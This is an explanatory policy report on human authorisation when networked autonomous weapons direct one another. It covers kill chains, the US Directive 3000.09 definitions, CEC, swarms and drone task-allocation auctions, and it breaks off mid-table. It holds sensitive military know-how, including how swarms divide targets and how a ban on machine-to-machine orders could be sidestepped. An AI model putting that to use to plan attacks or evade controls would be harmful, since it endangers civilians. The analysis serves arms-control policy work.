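# Human authorisation when autonomous weapons direct other weapons

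## Autonomous weapons, kill chains and human control

Armed forces are connecting their drones, sensors and missiles through shared networks, which let the machines pass decisions to one another. Suppose a scout drone flying along a road films a vehicle, and its image-recognition software labels the vehicle a military truck. The drone sends the label and position to a computer that tracks friendly drones in the area. The computer picks the nearest attack drone with enough battery and sends it the coordinates. The attack drone flies there, finds the truck again with its own camera and dives into it. People wrote the software and launched both drones, but no one had to approve any step between the sighting and the explosion.

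An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Much of the debate about such weapons has concerned a single machine and its operator, but here three machines share the work, and each sets off the next. A chained decision results when one machine's decision triggers or fixes another's, with no human decision between them. The policy question is whether states should bar a weapon from directing other friendly systems in this way until a human approves. Answering it requires defining "directing" and "approving" and working out how anyone could tell whether a military follows the rule.

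### The kill chain and command and control

Militaries use the term kill chain for the steps from detecting a target to attacking it and assessing the result. The usual American version has six steps. For the truck, with people doing the deciding, they would run like this:

1. Find. A sensor picks up something that might be a target, in this case a shape on the road.
2. Fix. An analyst watching the video works out what the shape is and exactly where it is.
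3. Track. The scout keeps the position current, since the truck is moving.
4. Target. A commander decides whether to attack, chooses a weapon, and checks the plan against the law, the rules of engagement (a military's own orders on when its forces may fire) and the whereabouts of friendly troops.
5. Engage. The weapon attacks.
6. Assess. Someone checks what the attack did. If the truck is still moving, part of the chain runs again.

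The "target" step involves most of the judgement, and it combines two different decisions, which weapon to use and whether to attack. Choosing the weapon depends largely on distance, battery life and warhead size, and software can do it well. In the opening case, no machine decided separately whether to attack the truck, because the label "military truck" was treated as settling the question.

People still carry out most steps of the kill chain in today's drone war. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one first-person-view drone (a drone that a pilot steers through its camera) takes three to six people. The roles include a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether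 to engage. The number of people needed for one small drone partly explains why militaries want software to take over parts of the chain. US doctrine has also moved in that direction. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, citing documents seen by Bloomberg, reports that the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets.

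Command and control is how commanders direct their forces along such a chain. Command is the authority to give orders. Control covers the staff, radios, displays and data links between machines that are used to carry out and correct those orders. In an older arrangement, a scout with no authority over the guns reports to an officer who has it, the officer decides, and the gunners obey. In the truck's case, the computer's message has the effect of an order, though no officer issued it. One could say that the message's authority comes from whoever switched the network on, or that it has none. Much of the disagreement over chained decisions is about this question.

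### Semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons

Much of the vocabulary comes from a US policy document, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known by its number, Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, traces it to November 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version. (The department has since September 2025 also used the name Department of War.)

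The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may still, by itself, find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and home in on the target. A "fire and forget" missile, which nobody steers after launch, counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that its seeker will find only what the operator chose.

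The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on how precisely a person has picked the target, not on how long the weapon flies alone. The directive draws this line fairly sharply, counting a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group but not a model of tank. An operator who sends a drone against the tank column now crossing a certain bridge is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the operator instead sends the same drone to hit any tank of a certain model within ten kilometres, it is an autonomous weapon.

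The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that *can* select targets, but a semi-autonomous weapon as one that its users *intend* to fire only at targets a person has selected. This difference in wording matters for networks. The same drone could meet both definitions, and the directive recognises weapons with both modes of operation. Which label applies may then depend on a software setting or a standing order that an observer cannot see. This overlap makes it unsurprising that, according to a July 2026 article in Just Security, people routinely conflate the neighbouring terms and "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning.

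Software does not count as an "operator", because the glossary defines an operator as a person. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 text used the term "human operator" and that the 2023 text dropped "human", but the definition makes this change smaller than it looks. If a computer chose the target, no operator selected it, so a drone that attacks it is not being used as a semi-autonomous weapon.

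These definitions may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year after that. In mid-August, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the version of 25 January 2023. No reissue has come to light since, so this report uses the 2023 definitions, though a newer text may exist.

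### In, on and out of the loop

Politicians and journalists usually describe human control by where the person stands in relation to a loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, rather than by the directive's categories. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person chooses or approves the target. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks unless a person watching stops it. Some ships' guns work this way against incoming missiles, which leave only seconds to react. With a human out of the loop, either nobody supervises the weapon's choices after activation or nobody can intervene.

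The directive's categories roughly correspond to having a human in, on or out of the loop. Semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, at least for choosing the target. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons have a human on the loop, who can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive still counts these as autonomous because they need no further human input to attack. Other autonomous weapons leave the human out of the loop.

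The match is loose enough to cause confusion even inside the Pentagon. *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from the news site NOTUS, quotes a Defense Department official who told the site in June 2026 that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive contains no such requirement, though the official may have been describing how the department operates in practice. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy, then the 2012 version, and the 2023 text does not use it either. The directive requires a design that allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise that judgement hours before an attack, when deciding to launch an autonomous weapon into a certain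 area.

The phrase "human in the loop" also assumes that there is only one loop. A kill chain spread over several machines has a decision at every link, and a person can be in the loop for some of these decisions but not others. Suppose an officer must press a button before an attack drone dives on a truck. The officer is in the loop for the engagement, but software picked the truck out of everything on the road and chose which drone to send, and the officer may see only the result. It is true that this system has a human in the loop, but that description doesn't specify which decisions the human makes.

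### From SAGE to networks of autonomous weapons

Machine links between sensors and weapons are much older than drones. In the late 1950s the US Air Force began operating SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, to defend against Soviet bombers. Radar stations digitised their detections and sent them over telephone lines to direction centres, where room-sized computers merged them into tracks and displayed the tracks on screens. Operators judged which tracks were hostile, assigned a fighter aircraft or a Bomarc long-range anti-aircraft missile to each hostile one, and ordered the engagement, often by pointing a light-sensitive "gun" at the screen. The computer then calculated the weapon's course to the target.

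At first, SAGE controllers passed the intercept course to pilots by voice radio. Later versions sent updates straight to the weapons. A data link fed steering commands to the fighter's autopilot, and the ground computer guided the Bomarc missile in flight until it was close enough to use its own radar. A machine was therefore sending commands to weapons, with no human relaying them, more than sixty years ago. SAGE automated much of the finding, tracking and steering, but each command served an engagement that a person had already ordered, against a track that a person had already picked out.

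Networks of autonomous weapons can automate that middle decision too. CSIS distinguishes autonomy on the platform, where a single drone navigates and finds its target without a link to its operator, from orchestration, a layer of software above the platforms. This software merges sensor feeds into one picture, keeps aircraft out of each other's way, assigns tasks and tracks each drone's position, for hundreds or thousands of machines at once. CSIS expects the same layer eventually to handle autonomous decisions along the whole kill chain, from detection to the choice and use of a weapon. Some networks may have no central computer, and the drones of a swarm (a group of uncrewed systems that coordinate on a shared task) divide the work among themselves.

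In such a network, one human decision to start a mission can cover a large number of attacks. Sensors and weapons may also be paired only at the moment of use. For example, CSIS wants an Army reconnaissance drone to be able to cue a Navy loitering munition (a weapon that circles until it has a target) because the munition is closer. The sailor who launched it would then not know in advance which sensor would direct it or where it would be sent. The weapon may receive only a position and a label, without the video they came from.

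The definitions are also hard to apply to networks. In the truck's case, no single machine clearly does everything that the directive's test describes. The scout identifies a target but cannot attack, the computer assigns the target but carries no warhead, and the attack drone engages what the computer sent it to engage. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to unarmed platforms, or to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so on a narrow reading it does not cover the scout or the computer. On a broader reading, all three form one weapon system, which clearly selects and engages targets without an operator. The department's dictionary gives some support to the broader reading, since it counts the related equipment that a weapon needs as part of the weapon system. The narrow reading would also, awkwardly, let a military take a weapon outside the definition by putting the camera on one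 aircraft and the explosive on another. CSIS would remove the doubt by rewriting the definition to cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets, whether it is inside a munition or is the software that commands one.

The United States' progress toward fielding such a network is less clear than the plans suggest. CSIS describes American orchestration software as fragmented, with each drone maker supplying a program for its own products and each service building its own version of similar software. The Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made the backbone of its joint command-and-control effort in March 2026, grew out of intelligence and targeting work, and CSIS doubts that it can yet run thousands of uncrewed platforms in real time. The Pentagon now wants to bring its drone efforts under a single headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines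 to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's initial operating capability.

### The law of armed conflict and the forum for new rules

An attack must comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, however the weapons involved are networked. Three of its duties come up constantly in this debate. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that limit civilian harm,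 and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out these duties in detail. As principles of customary law, they also bind states that never joined the protocol, including the United States.

Applying distinction to the truck means determining whether it is a military vehicle. Proportionality depends on who else is on the road and on the military advantage of destroying the truck. Precautions include checking the target again before the weapon dives and having a way to cancel the attack if a school bus pulls up alongside.

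States mainly use the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to discuss whether autonomous weapons need their own rules. This 1980 treaty restricts weapons such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its members first discussed autonomous weapons in 2014, and in 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on the subject, which first met in 2017. The group consists of government delegations and is open to every member state, and outside organisations attend as observers. It drafts text and makes recommendations by consensus, so one government can hold up a result that nearly all the others want. Since 2024 the group has been working through a draft text for a possible agreement.

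## What it means for one weapon to direct another

Machines on a military network exchange many kinds of message, from routine position reports to orders to attack. A ban on one weapon directing another would have to cover only some of these messages, or the network would stop working. The messages can be roughly ranked by how much they leave the receiver to decide.

### A ladder of messages

The examples below use the scout, the computer and the attack drone that between them destroyed the truck.

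| Message | Example | What the receiver may refuse | What a human has already decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting data | "Vehicle here, moving north" | Everything; it can ignore the report | To connect the machines and let them share data |
| Cueing | "Possible military truck here" | Whether to look, and what to conclude | Which kinds of object deserve a look |
| Recommending | "Drone 7 is best placed to attack this truck" | The whole proposal | How to rank the options |
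| Assigning a task | "Drone 7, search this road for the truck" | The task, but usually only for practical reasons such as a low battery | The mission, and usually its area and target types |
| Ordering an attack | "Attack the truck here" | The attack, if a built-in check fails (the camera finds no truck) | Sometimes this truck, sometimes only "military trucks in this area" |
| Changing the receiver's limits | "You may now attack any vehicle within 20 km" | Nothing, unless the designers locked the limits | The old limits, which the message replaces |

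Nothing in the technology guarantees that human decisions get more specific as the receiver loses its freedom to refuse, although they did in SAGE, where an operator had picked out the bomber before the computer steered anything towards it. The International Committee of the Red Cross position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) stresses that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. The user has activated the weapon and accepted a target profile, a general description such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. If another machine then orders that weapon to attack, the order may be the first decision that anyone or anything has made about that particular vehicle.

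Changing a weapon's limits also affects every decision it makes afterwards. A drone ordered to attack a truck hits that one truck, but a drone given wider limits may hit many without receiving another message.

The US Navy already runs a network, the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), that carries several of these messages. It links ships and radar aircraft so that they can defend one another against aircraft and cruise missiles. The Navy first tried a prototype at sea in 1990. In August 2025 its ship-systems command, NAVSEA, called the concept a cornerstone of Aegis, the Navy's main air-defence system for warships. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), written by staff of the Johns Hopkins University laboratory that conceived the network, explains how it works.

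Each ship's radar sends its raw measurements to all the other ships, and a processor on every ship combines them into the same set of tracks. If a ship's own radar has not picked up one of these tracks, its combat system can automatically point the radar at the spot, but only if the track meets criteria set on that ship and the radar has time and energy to spare. This is therefore a cue that the receiver can refuse. One ship, the net control unit, can switch on a program that sends every ship engagement recommendations based on calculations for the whole force. It can also send out rules for identifying and engaging targets, and every ship applies the same rules. This comes close to changing the receivers' limits, though the rules come from an operator's console and the machines only distribute them.

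### Form, effect and refusal

The simplest definition of directing depends on the type of message sent, which makes it easy to check but possible to evade. Under this definition, a machine is directing if it sends a message that the network's protocol classes as a task or attack order, but not if it sends a track or a picture. Anyone with the message logs could apply this test. However, engineers choose the message types, and the same data can serve as a cue or as the basis for firing, depending on what the receiver does with it. For example, a U.S. Navy budget document for fiscal year 2018 describes Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) data that a ship can use either to cue its own sensors or to engage a target that it is not tracking itself. A military that wanted to get around a ban on machine-to-machine attack orders could send positions instead and set its drones to attack whatever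 they found there.

A definition by effect closes this loophole because it depends on what the receiver did as a result of the message. If the attack drone would have kept circling without the message, and dived on the truck because of it, the sender directed the drone. But nearly every useful message changes what its receiver does. A drone that broadcasts its position causes others to steer around it, and a drone that reports a storm may cause the whole group to return to base. Taken literally, this definition would require an officer to authorise even the position broadcasts that drones use to avoid collisions.

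The remaining option is to ask whether the receiving weapon could have declined. This fits the ordinary distinction between binding orders and advice, but it depends on what counts as declining. A drone will decline an attack if its battery is flat or its camera shows an empty road, but neither check assesses whether the vehicle is a proper target. The ability to decline matters here only if the receiver has an independent basis for declining, such as its own evidence about what the vehicle is or a list of places it must not attack, and that basis can stop the attack.

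A cue can become an order without any change to the message if the weapon receiving it can no longer refuse. Suppose the computer sends the attack drone a hundred cues in a week, each with a position and the label "possible military truck". The drone checks every one with its own camera and attacks only when its software puts the chance of a military truck at 90% or more. It rejects thirty of them. Then an engineer lowers the threshold to zero, perhaps because the camera performs badly at dusk and the drone has been missing real trucks. The following week the computer sends the same hundred cues, and the drone attacks a hundred times. The computer's label now determines whether the drone attacks, so the computer is in effect giving orders.

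A drone that accepts nearly every cue may still be checking each one carefully, because an accurate scout sends few bad cues. To find out whether the drone is checking cues or just obeying them, testers would have to send bad ones, such as a school bus labelled "military truck", and see whether it rejects them.

On the most workable definition, one weapon directs another when it makes the other move, search or attack by sending a message the other is built to obey, whatever the protocol calls that message. A receiver set to act on every cue counts as built to obey cues, but one that weighs each cue against its own evidence does not.

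Directing differs from a chained decision, although the two often occur together. A cue that prompts a drone to look and judge for itself triggers the next decision in a chain, while an order that leaves the drone nothing to judge fixes that decision. SAGE's computer directed weapons, but it involved no chained decision about whom to attack because operators had already made that decision. When a scout's report leads a drone with real discretion to attack, the two machines' decisions form a chain, but the scout has not directed the drone. A bar on directing would therefore not cover the attack, and only the rules for single autonomous weapons would apply. The case for an approval gate is clearest where one machine directs another to attack and no person has decided on that attack.

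### Hard cases

The CBU-105 is a bomb-shaped dispenser that steers itself to a point above a group of vehicles and releases 40 small warheads called skeets. Each skeet uses laser and infrared sensors to find and attack an armoured vehicle. US forces used the weapon in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, explains why the Pentagon calls it semi-autonomous in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the Washington think tank CNAS. A person has selected the group of vehicles, and the Pentagon's directive accepts a "specific target group" as a human selection. The ICRC counts sensor-fused munitions, the class to which the CBU-105 belongs, as autonomous weapons. The Pentagon and the ICRC agree on how such a weapon works but disagree about whether choosing the group is enough human selection.

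The dispenser directs the skeets only to search. It determines when they start looking and roughly where, within an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet, and a skeet cannot prevent its own release. The dispenser doesn't assign a vehicle to any skeet, and a skeet that finds no vehicle doesn't attack. Since a person has already chosen this target group in this place, an approval gate between dispenser and skeets would add little. Work argues that keeping a human in the loop would require 40 operators, one for each skeet, with only seconds to act. That number seems too high, because one person could approve or cancel the whole release, but that person would still have very little time.

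CEC poses the opposite problem, because the sender issues no order but may supply everything the shot depends on. A ship in the network can fire a missile and guide it to a target using another ship's radar, even if its own radar never finds the target. Formally, the distant ship has only reported data, even though the shot could not have happened without that data. Whether it has directed the firing ship depends on who can decline to fire, and normally the firing ship's crew can. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) notes that Aegis requires a person to insert a physical key before it can fire a missile. Commanders also plan for such shots in advance. *Tactical Decision Aid for CEC Engage on Remote* (Duhon, 2002) presents a planning tool that shows them where to station up to eight Aegis cruisers so that the ships can use each other's radars against low-flying missiles.

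But Aegis also has an automatic mode, which leaves the crew only on the loop. If a crew let that mode act on remote tracks, another ship's radar data could set off a launch with no human decision in between. The track would then work much like an attack order, although its format had not changed. The Johns Hopkins staff describe remote engagement as "essentially transparent" to operators, so the crew might not notice that the track came from another ship. Operators can display which sensors contribute to a track, but they would need a reason to do so.

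A drone that carries and releases smaller drones may or may not be directing them. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes US tests in which military aircraft released 103 small Perdix drones. Air Force planners asked for a flight plan for each drone, but the drones worked out their own paths in flight, so the planners had to learn to assign them a box of airspace instead. Suppose an uncrewed carrier released armed drones in the same way. If a person chose the box and the release point, the carrier would be doing the same job as the CBU-105's dispenser. If the carrier instead released the drones where its sensors detected a possible target, and loaded a new search area into each one, it would be setting their mission, and no person would have approved the area they searched.

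A weapon might also send an unarmed drone ahead to jam an enemy radar. This counts as directing because the jammer is built to follow commands. It is less clear whether it should need approval. Directive 3000.09 does not cover unarmed platforms, and moving a jammer a few kilometres harms nobody. But the jamming may allow an attack to go ahead, or it may disrupt a civilian airport. It seems reasonable to let machines reposition jammers without approval but require it for jamming that forms part of an attack.

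A message usually gives the sender less control over a crewed aircraft than over a drone. If the pilot can refuse, even an order works as a recommendation, and the pilot's decision means that one weapon is no longer directing the other. The exception is an aircraft whose autopilot takes commands directly from the network, as in SAGE's later fighters. The network then directs the flying, though the pilot may still control the weapons.

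When a weapon directs one that belongs to an allied state, it becomes unclear whose approval counts. *Navy asks L3Harris to provide tactical networking to coordinate sensors and weapons*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, describes a Navy order for CEC equipment that includes work for Canada, so this is a practical matter. Suppose that one state's drone sends an attack order to an ally's missile launcher, which is set to accept it. An officer in the first state authorised the drone's mission, and an officer in the second agreed to connect the launcher. Neither approved this attack, and each may assume that the other did. The two states may also have different rules of engagement and belong to different treaties. A ban that covered only a state's own weapons would miss this case, so "friendly" should include allies. The approval should probably come from the state that owns the launcher,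 because its forces would be carrying out the attack under its rules.

### Is a swarm one weapon or many?

To apply a bar on directing "other" systems, people must be able to tell where one weapon ends and the next begins. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no agreed definition of a swarm, and some experts would apply the word to as few as two robots. Some designs have leader robots that assign tasks to individual members. If an enemy destroys the leader, another robot can take over, such as the one with the lowest tail number. Other designs broadcast a command to the whole group and let the members divide the work, sometimes by auction. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli suggest that one could argue that a swarm, once launched, exercises tactical control over its own elements.

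Verbruggen treats a swarm as a way of arranging systems rather than a type of system, and it may include crewed aircraft or fixed sensors. In her account, a group is a swarm if its members communicate and coordinate with each other. The CBU-105's skeets would not qualify, because each searches independently. Her definition is awkward for the bar, which would regulate largely the same messages that turn a group of drones into a swarm.

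There is good reason to call a swarm one weapon, since people may launch it with a single command against a single target. According to the chief executive of the Emirati company Halcon, for example, once its Hunter 2-S swarming attack drones have identified a target, they decide among themselves how many are needed to destroy it. Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at West Point, analyses the swarm as one weapon system in the Lieber Institute's *Hunter 2-S Swarming Attack Drones* (2022). He sees the choice of how many drones to use as a part of attack planning that has moved from people to machines. If a person has selected the target, as he understands the design, it hardly matters which drones hit it. The phrase "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons" in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) would also let a swarm count as one system.

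But if a swarm is one weapon, the bar never applies inside it. A leader drone could send fifty others against fifty targets without human authorisation. Militaries would also have an incentive to describe any network as a single weapon. The Johns Hopkins staff wrote in 1995 that ships linked by CEC could operate as a "single, distributed, theater defensive system". Taken literally, this would make a fleet one weapon even with a captain on every ship, and the bar would not apply when one ship directed another's weapons.

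Treating a swarm as one weapon also brings burdens. The ICRC holds that commanders must ensure that every strike a weapon might carry out would be lawful, over the whole area and period of its operation. The more drones that count as one weapon, the more possible strikes its commander has to assess before launch. *Regulating armed swarms under international law* (Pollard, 2024) assesses a swarm from the moment a person authorises its deployment, and concludes that a significant number of autonomous swarm deployments would break the proportionality rule in Additional Protocol I. The GGE's December 2025 draft, since followed by a June 2026 version, also asks states to ensure that "the system" cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention. This wording covers a leader that widens a follower's limits if the swarm is one system, because the system is then modifying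 itself, but it may not if the leader and follower are separate systems.

Treating every drone as a separate weapon avoids the loophole but makes the bar unworkable. A swarm of 103 drones contains 5,253 pairs, and any pair might need to exchange tasks within seconds. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli think that directly controlling each robot in a swarm is impossible and even counterproductive, and that human control has to shift to the swarm as a whole. Requiring approval for each internal task would in practice ban swarms. That policy may be defensible, but a state that wanted it could ban swarms openly. Counting drones separately can also weaken other limits. Under a limit of one attack per weapon, 103 drones could make 103 attacks without anyone having approved that total.

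It makes more sense to draw the boundary around whatever a person has authorised as a unit. For a given mission, a group would count as one weapon if it met four conditions:

- A person authorised this particular group for this mission, knowing which machines it contained.
- One mission envelope covers the whole group, including the total number of attacks, and no member can widen it.
- No member takes orders from a machine outside the group or gives orders to one.
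- The military has tested the members together. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for working out a swarm's behaviour from the rules its members follow, so tests of single drones are not enough.

The CBU-105 fits these conditions easily, with one target group and at most 40 attacks. The Hunter 2-S would probably fit too, if an operator selects the target and the drones have trained and flown as a group. CEC would not fit, because ships can join and leave the network while it runs. The opening case would not fit either if the computer could call on any friendly drone in the area, since nobody would have approved that set of machines together. In the plan CSIS favours, the Army drone's cue to a Navy munition would cross a boundary between two groups. If the munition were set to act on every cue, a human would need to approve each cue before it took effect.

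Under this test, members of an authorised group could pass tasks to one another freely. A human would have to authorise any order that crossed the group's boundary and any change a machine tried to make to the envelope. A military could exploit the test by drawing the boundary very wide, for instance by authorising 5,000 drones as one weapon to attack military vehicles across a province for a month. No drone in that group would be directing an "other" weapon, so their attacks could be restricted only by limiting the envelope's area, duration and number of attacks.

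## How networked weapons divide targets among themselves

Even when a person has authorised a group of drones as one weapon, the software still has to decide which drone goes to which target, a problem engineers call task allocation. Each method works the same way whether the task is photographing a field or attacking a truck. The methods differ in where the choice is made, which determines whether there is a single point where the software could stop and wait for a person.

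### Central planners and hierarchies

In the simplest design, a central planner collects every drone's position, battery level and payload, makes a plan, and sends each drone its task. The drones coordinate only through the planner. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare this to air traffic control, where the tower coordinates the traffic and the pilots fly their own aircraft. The computer that sent the attack drone to the truck was a central planner.

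Because one machine holds all the information, it can compare whole plans. Verbruggen counts this among the strengths of central control, along with behaviour that is easier to plan in advance, but notes that commands spread slowly through the group. Finding the best plan is easy if each drone takes one target but much harder if each has to visit several in order, so planners often use a plan that is good enough. The main weakness is that an enemy can stop the whole group by destroying the planner. Another drone can take over only if it has the necessary hardware and software.

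In a hierarchy, the planner gives each of several leader drones a share of the work, and each leader divides its share among its own squad, so losing a leader disables one squad at most. Orders take longer to reach the drones at the bottom as the group grows, and experts told Ekelhof and Persi Paoli that the design works best in small groups. In both designs it is easy to tell which drones direct the others, because leaders send tasks and followers carry them out.

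### The contract net

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, showed how computers could hand out work with no permanent leader. His example was a network of sensors and processors that mapped vehicle traffic over a large area. Any machine with a task to hand out becomes the "manager" for that task, and the negotiation has three steps:

1. The manager announces the task, with a short description, the conditions a bidder must meet and a deadline.
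2. Idle machines that meet the conditions rank the announcements they have received and bid on the one that suits them best.
3. The manager ranks the bids and awards the task to the best bidder, which becomes the "contractor".

A machine can be the manager of one task and the contractor for another. A contractor can split its task and announce the pieces, so one award may lead to several more. If a contractor fails, its manager can announce the task again. If a manager cancels a contract, the contractor stops work and ends every subcontract beneath it, which would be useful for recalling an attack.

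A message's name is a poor guide to whether it is an order. Bids in Smith's system are binding, so the winner of an auction cannot refuse the award. Smith considered allowing refusals but noted that they would require at least one extra message per transaction. A manager that already has a suitable machine on record can skip the bidding and send it the task in a "directed award", which the machine may refuse, giving a reason. The auction award is therefore the stronger order if the test is whether the receiver can refuse, even though the directed award looks more like a command.

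Under these rules, an attack drone would be committed to attacking a truck from the moment it bid. If a military wanted the drone to check the truck with its own camera first, the check would have to come before the bid, when the drone might still be too far away to see the truck. Otherwise, the military would have to let the drone withdraw after bidding, and bids would no longer be binding.

### A worked auction

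Suppose three drones can each take one of two tasks. Each drone has a score for how well it suits each task, based on factors such as distance, battery and payload.

| Drone | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 5 |

A simple auction accepts the highest bid first, so A wins task 1 with a bid of 9. With A busy, C wins task 2 by bidding 5 against B's 3, and the total is 14. The best split gives task 2 to A and task 1 to B, for a total of 15. The auction doesn't produce this split because its first step ignores how much A would have added on task 2.

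This shortcut always achieves at least half the best possible total score. Each bid it accepts rules out at most two pairings from the best plan, one with the same drone and one with the same task, and neither can score higher than the accepted bid. For most purposes, the possible loss is acceptable because the shortcut is faster.

The inputs to the scores matter more than the missing point. If the formula counts distance and battery but not warhead size, the auction may send the drone with the largest warhead to the truck parked nearest a house. An engineer decided that part of the attack plan, perhaps months earlier, when choosing what the formula would measure.

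Suppose the enemy shoots A down on its way to task 1. The manager stops receiving A's reports and announces the task again. C is busy with task 2, so B wins with its bid of 8. No human takes part in this reassignment. B carries out task 1, and the new total is 13, the best that B and C can manage.

If task 1 was an attack, the manager directed B to attack when it sent the award. The award was the order because B was built to obey it. The announcement did not require any recipient to act, and B itself sent the bid.

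But the same auction can run without a manager. Each drone broadcasts its bids, and every drone applies the same rule to the same list, giving each task to the highest bidder. While A is flying, B does not take task 1 because A's bid of 9 is higher than B's bid of 8. When A's broadcasts stop, its bid expires, B's becomes the highest, and B attacks. A rule against sending attack orders without approval would not prohibit this attack, because nobody sent an order.

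The gate therefore has to be triggered by a drone committing itself to a target, not by a type of message. Whether B then needs new approval depends on what the officer first approved. If the officer picked the target and authorised the whole group to attack it, an arrangement that Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe, that authorisation covers B's takeover. B would need new approval if the officer had agreed to the attack only because A carried a small warhead and there was a house by the road. An officer who cares which drone attacks should specify that in the mission envelope, for instance as a maximum warhead size.

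### Agreement among equals

*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) developed the auction without a manager into a practical method for fleets of autonomous vehicles. In its consensus-based bundle algorithm, each vehicle can hold several tasks, and the fleet alternates between two phases. In the first, each vehicle adds tasks to its own plan and bids on them. It bids higher the more a task would improve its plan, so a drone already heading for one truck will usually bid high on another truck nearby. In the second phase, neighbouring vehicles compare bids, and each task goes to the highest bidder. A vehicle that loses a task also gives up the tasks it added afterwards, because it calculated those bids for a route that included the lost task. The two phases repeat until the assignments stop changing.

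The vehicles need to share only their bids, not their positions or routes. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues used the algorithm in a simulated mission to find, track and destroy targets. It could plan ten tasks for four vehicles in under a second. The algorithm guarantees that no two vehicles end up with the same task, as long as every vehicle can send messages to every other, directly or through relays.

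In Cummings and colleagues' system, the operator had to say whether each target was hostile, approve each new list of tasks before the vehicles received it, and approve each weapon launch. Once the vehicles had an approved list, they divided the tasks among themselves and could swap them without the operator.

It made sense to have the operator approve the tasks and leave the assignments to the vehicles, because the vehicles replanned once a second. In an MIT thesis on the same system, *Human-Guided Management of Collaborating Unmanned Vehicles in Degraded Communication Environments*, Southern (2010) found that operators took 5.2 seconds on average to review a plan. An operator asked to approve the assignments could be approving a version the vehicles had already revised several times.

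### Local rules

Drones can also divide targets with no task list, bids or leader, much as a flock of birds turns together although each bird reacts only to its neighbours. Each drone could follow three rules: keep its distance from the others, head for the nearest vehicle that fits the target profile, and turn away if two other drones are closer to that vehicle. Ten such drones released above five trucks might well spread themselves out at two per truck. No machine would have held a plan assigning drones to trucks, although an observer could describe the allocation afterwards.

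At an approval gate, a person approves a specific assignment, such as "drone 7 will attack truck 3". Under local rules, that assignment may not be settled until moments before the attack, because any small movement by a neighbour could send drone 7 elsewhere. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli call this kind of coordination "emergent", and it makes the group's behaviour extremely hard to predict. They cite experts who compare it to a jazz ensemble, in which the musicians coordinate by reacting to each other.

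Designers could still make each drone wait for an operator's approval just before it attacks. This would control individual attacks, but nobody would have approved how the group divided its targets, and fifty drones might send fifty requests within a few seconds. The operator's delay in answering one drone can also redirect others. If drone 7 circles over truck 3 while it waits, its neighbours react to its presence and may turn towards other vehicles.

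One partial remedy is to give every drone a library of behaviours, such as "search this area" and "attack", and let a person choose which one the group runs. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli say that the human then acts as a switch. This choice is a natural point at which to require human authorisation, and it makes the group's behaviour more predictable, though the group copes less well with situations its designers did not foresee. However, a person who chooses "attack" approves only the start of the attack, not its targets. In some versions, a drone that finds the right kind of object switches from searching to tracking or targeting without needing a person to approve the change.

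### Where a gate could sit and what it would delay

The gate's position determines how much of the group has to wait.

| Design | Where the gate could sit | What waits for a person | What happens if links fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central planner | Between the finished plan and the planner's orders | The whole group, once per plan | Drones that lose the planner finish their last task, wait or go home, depending on their settings |
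| Hierarchy | At the top planner or at each squad leader | The whole group, or one squad | A squad can carry on under its own leader, with no gate unless the leader has one |
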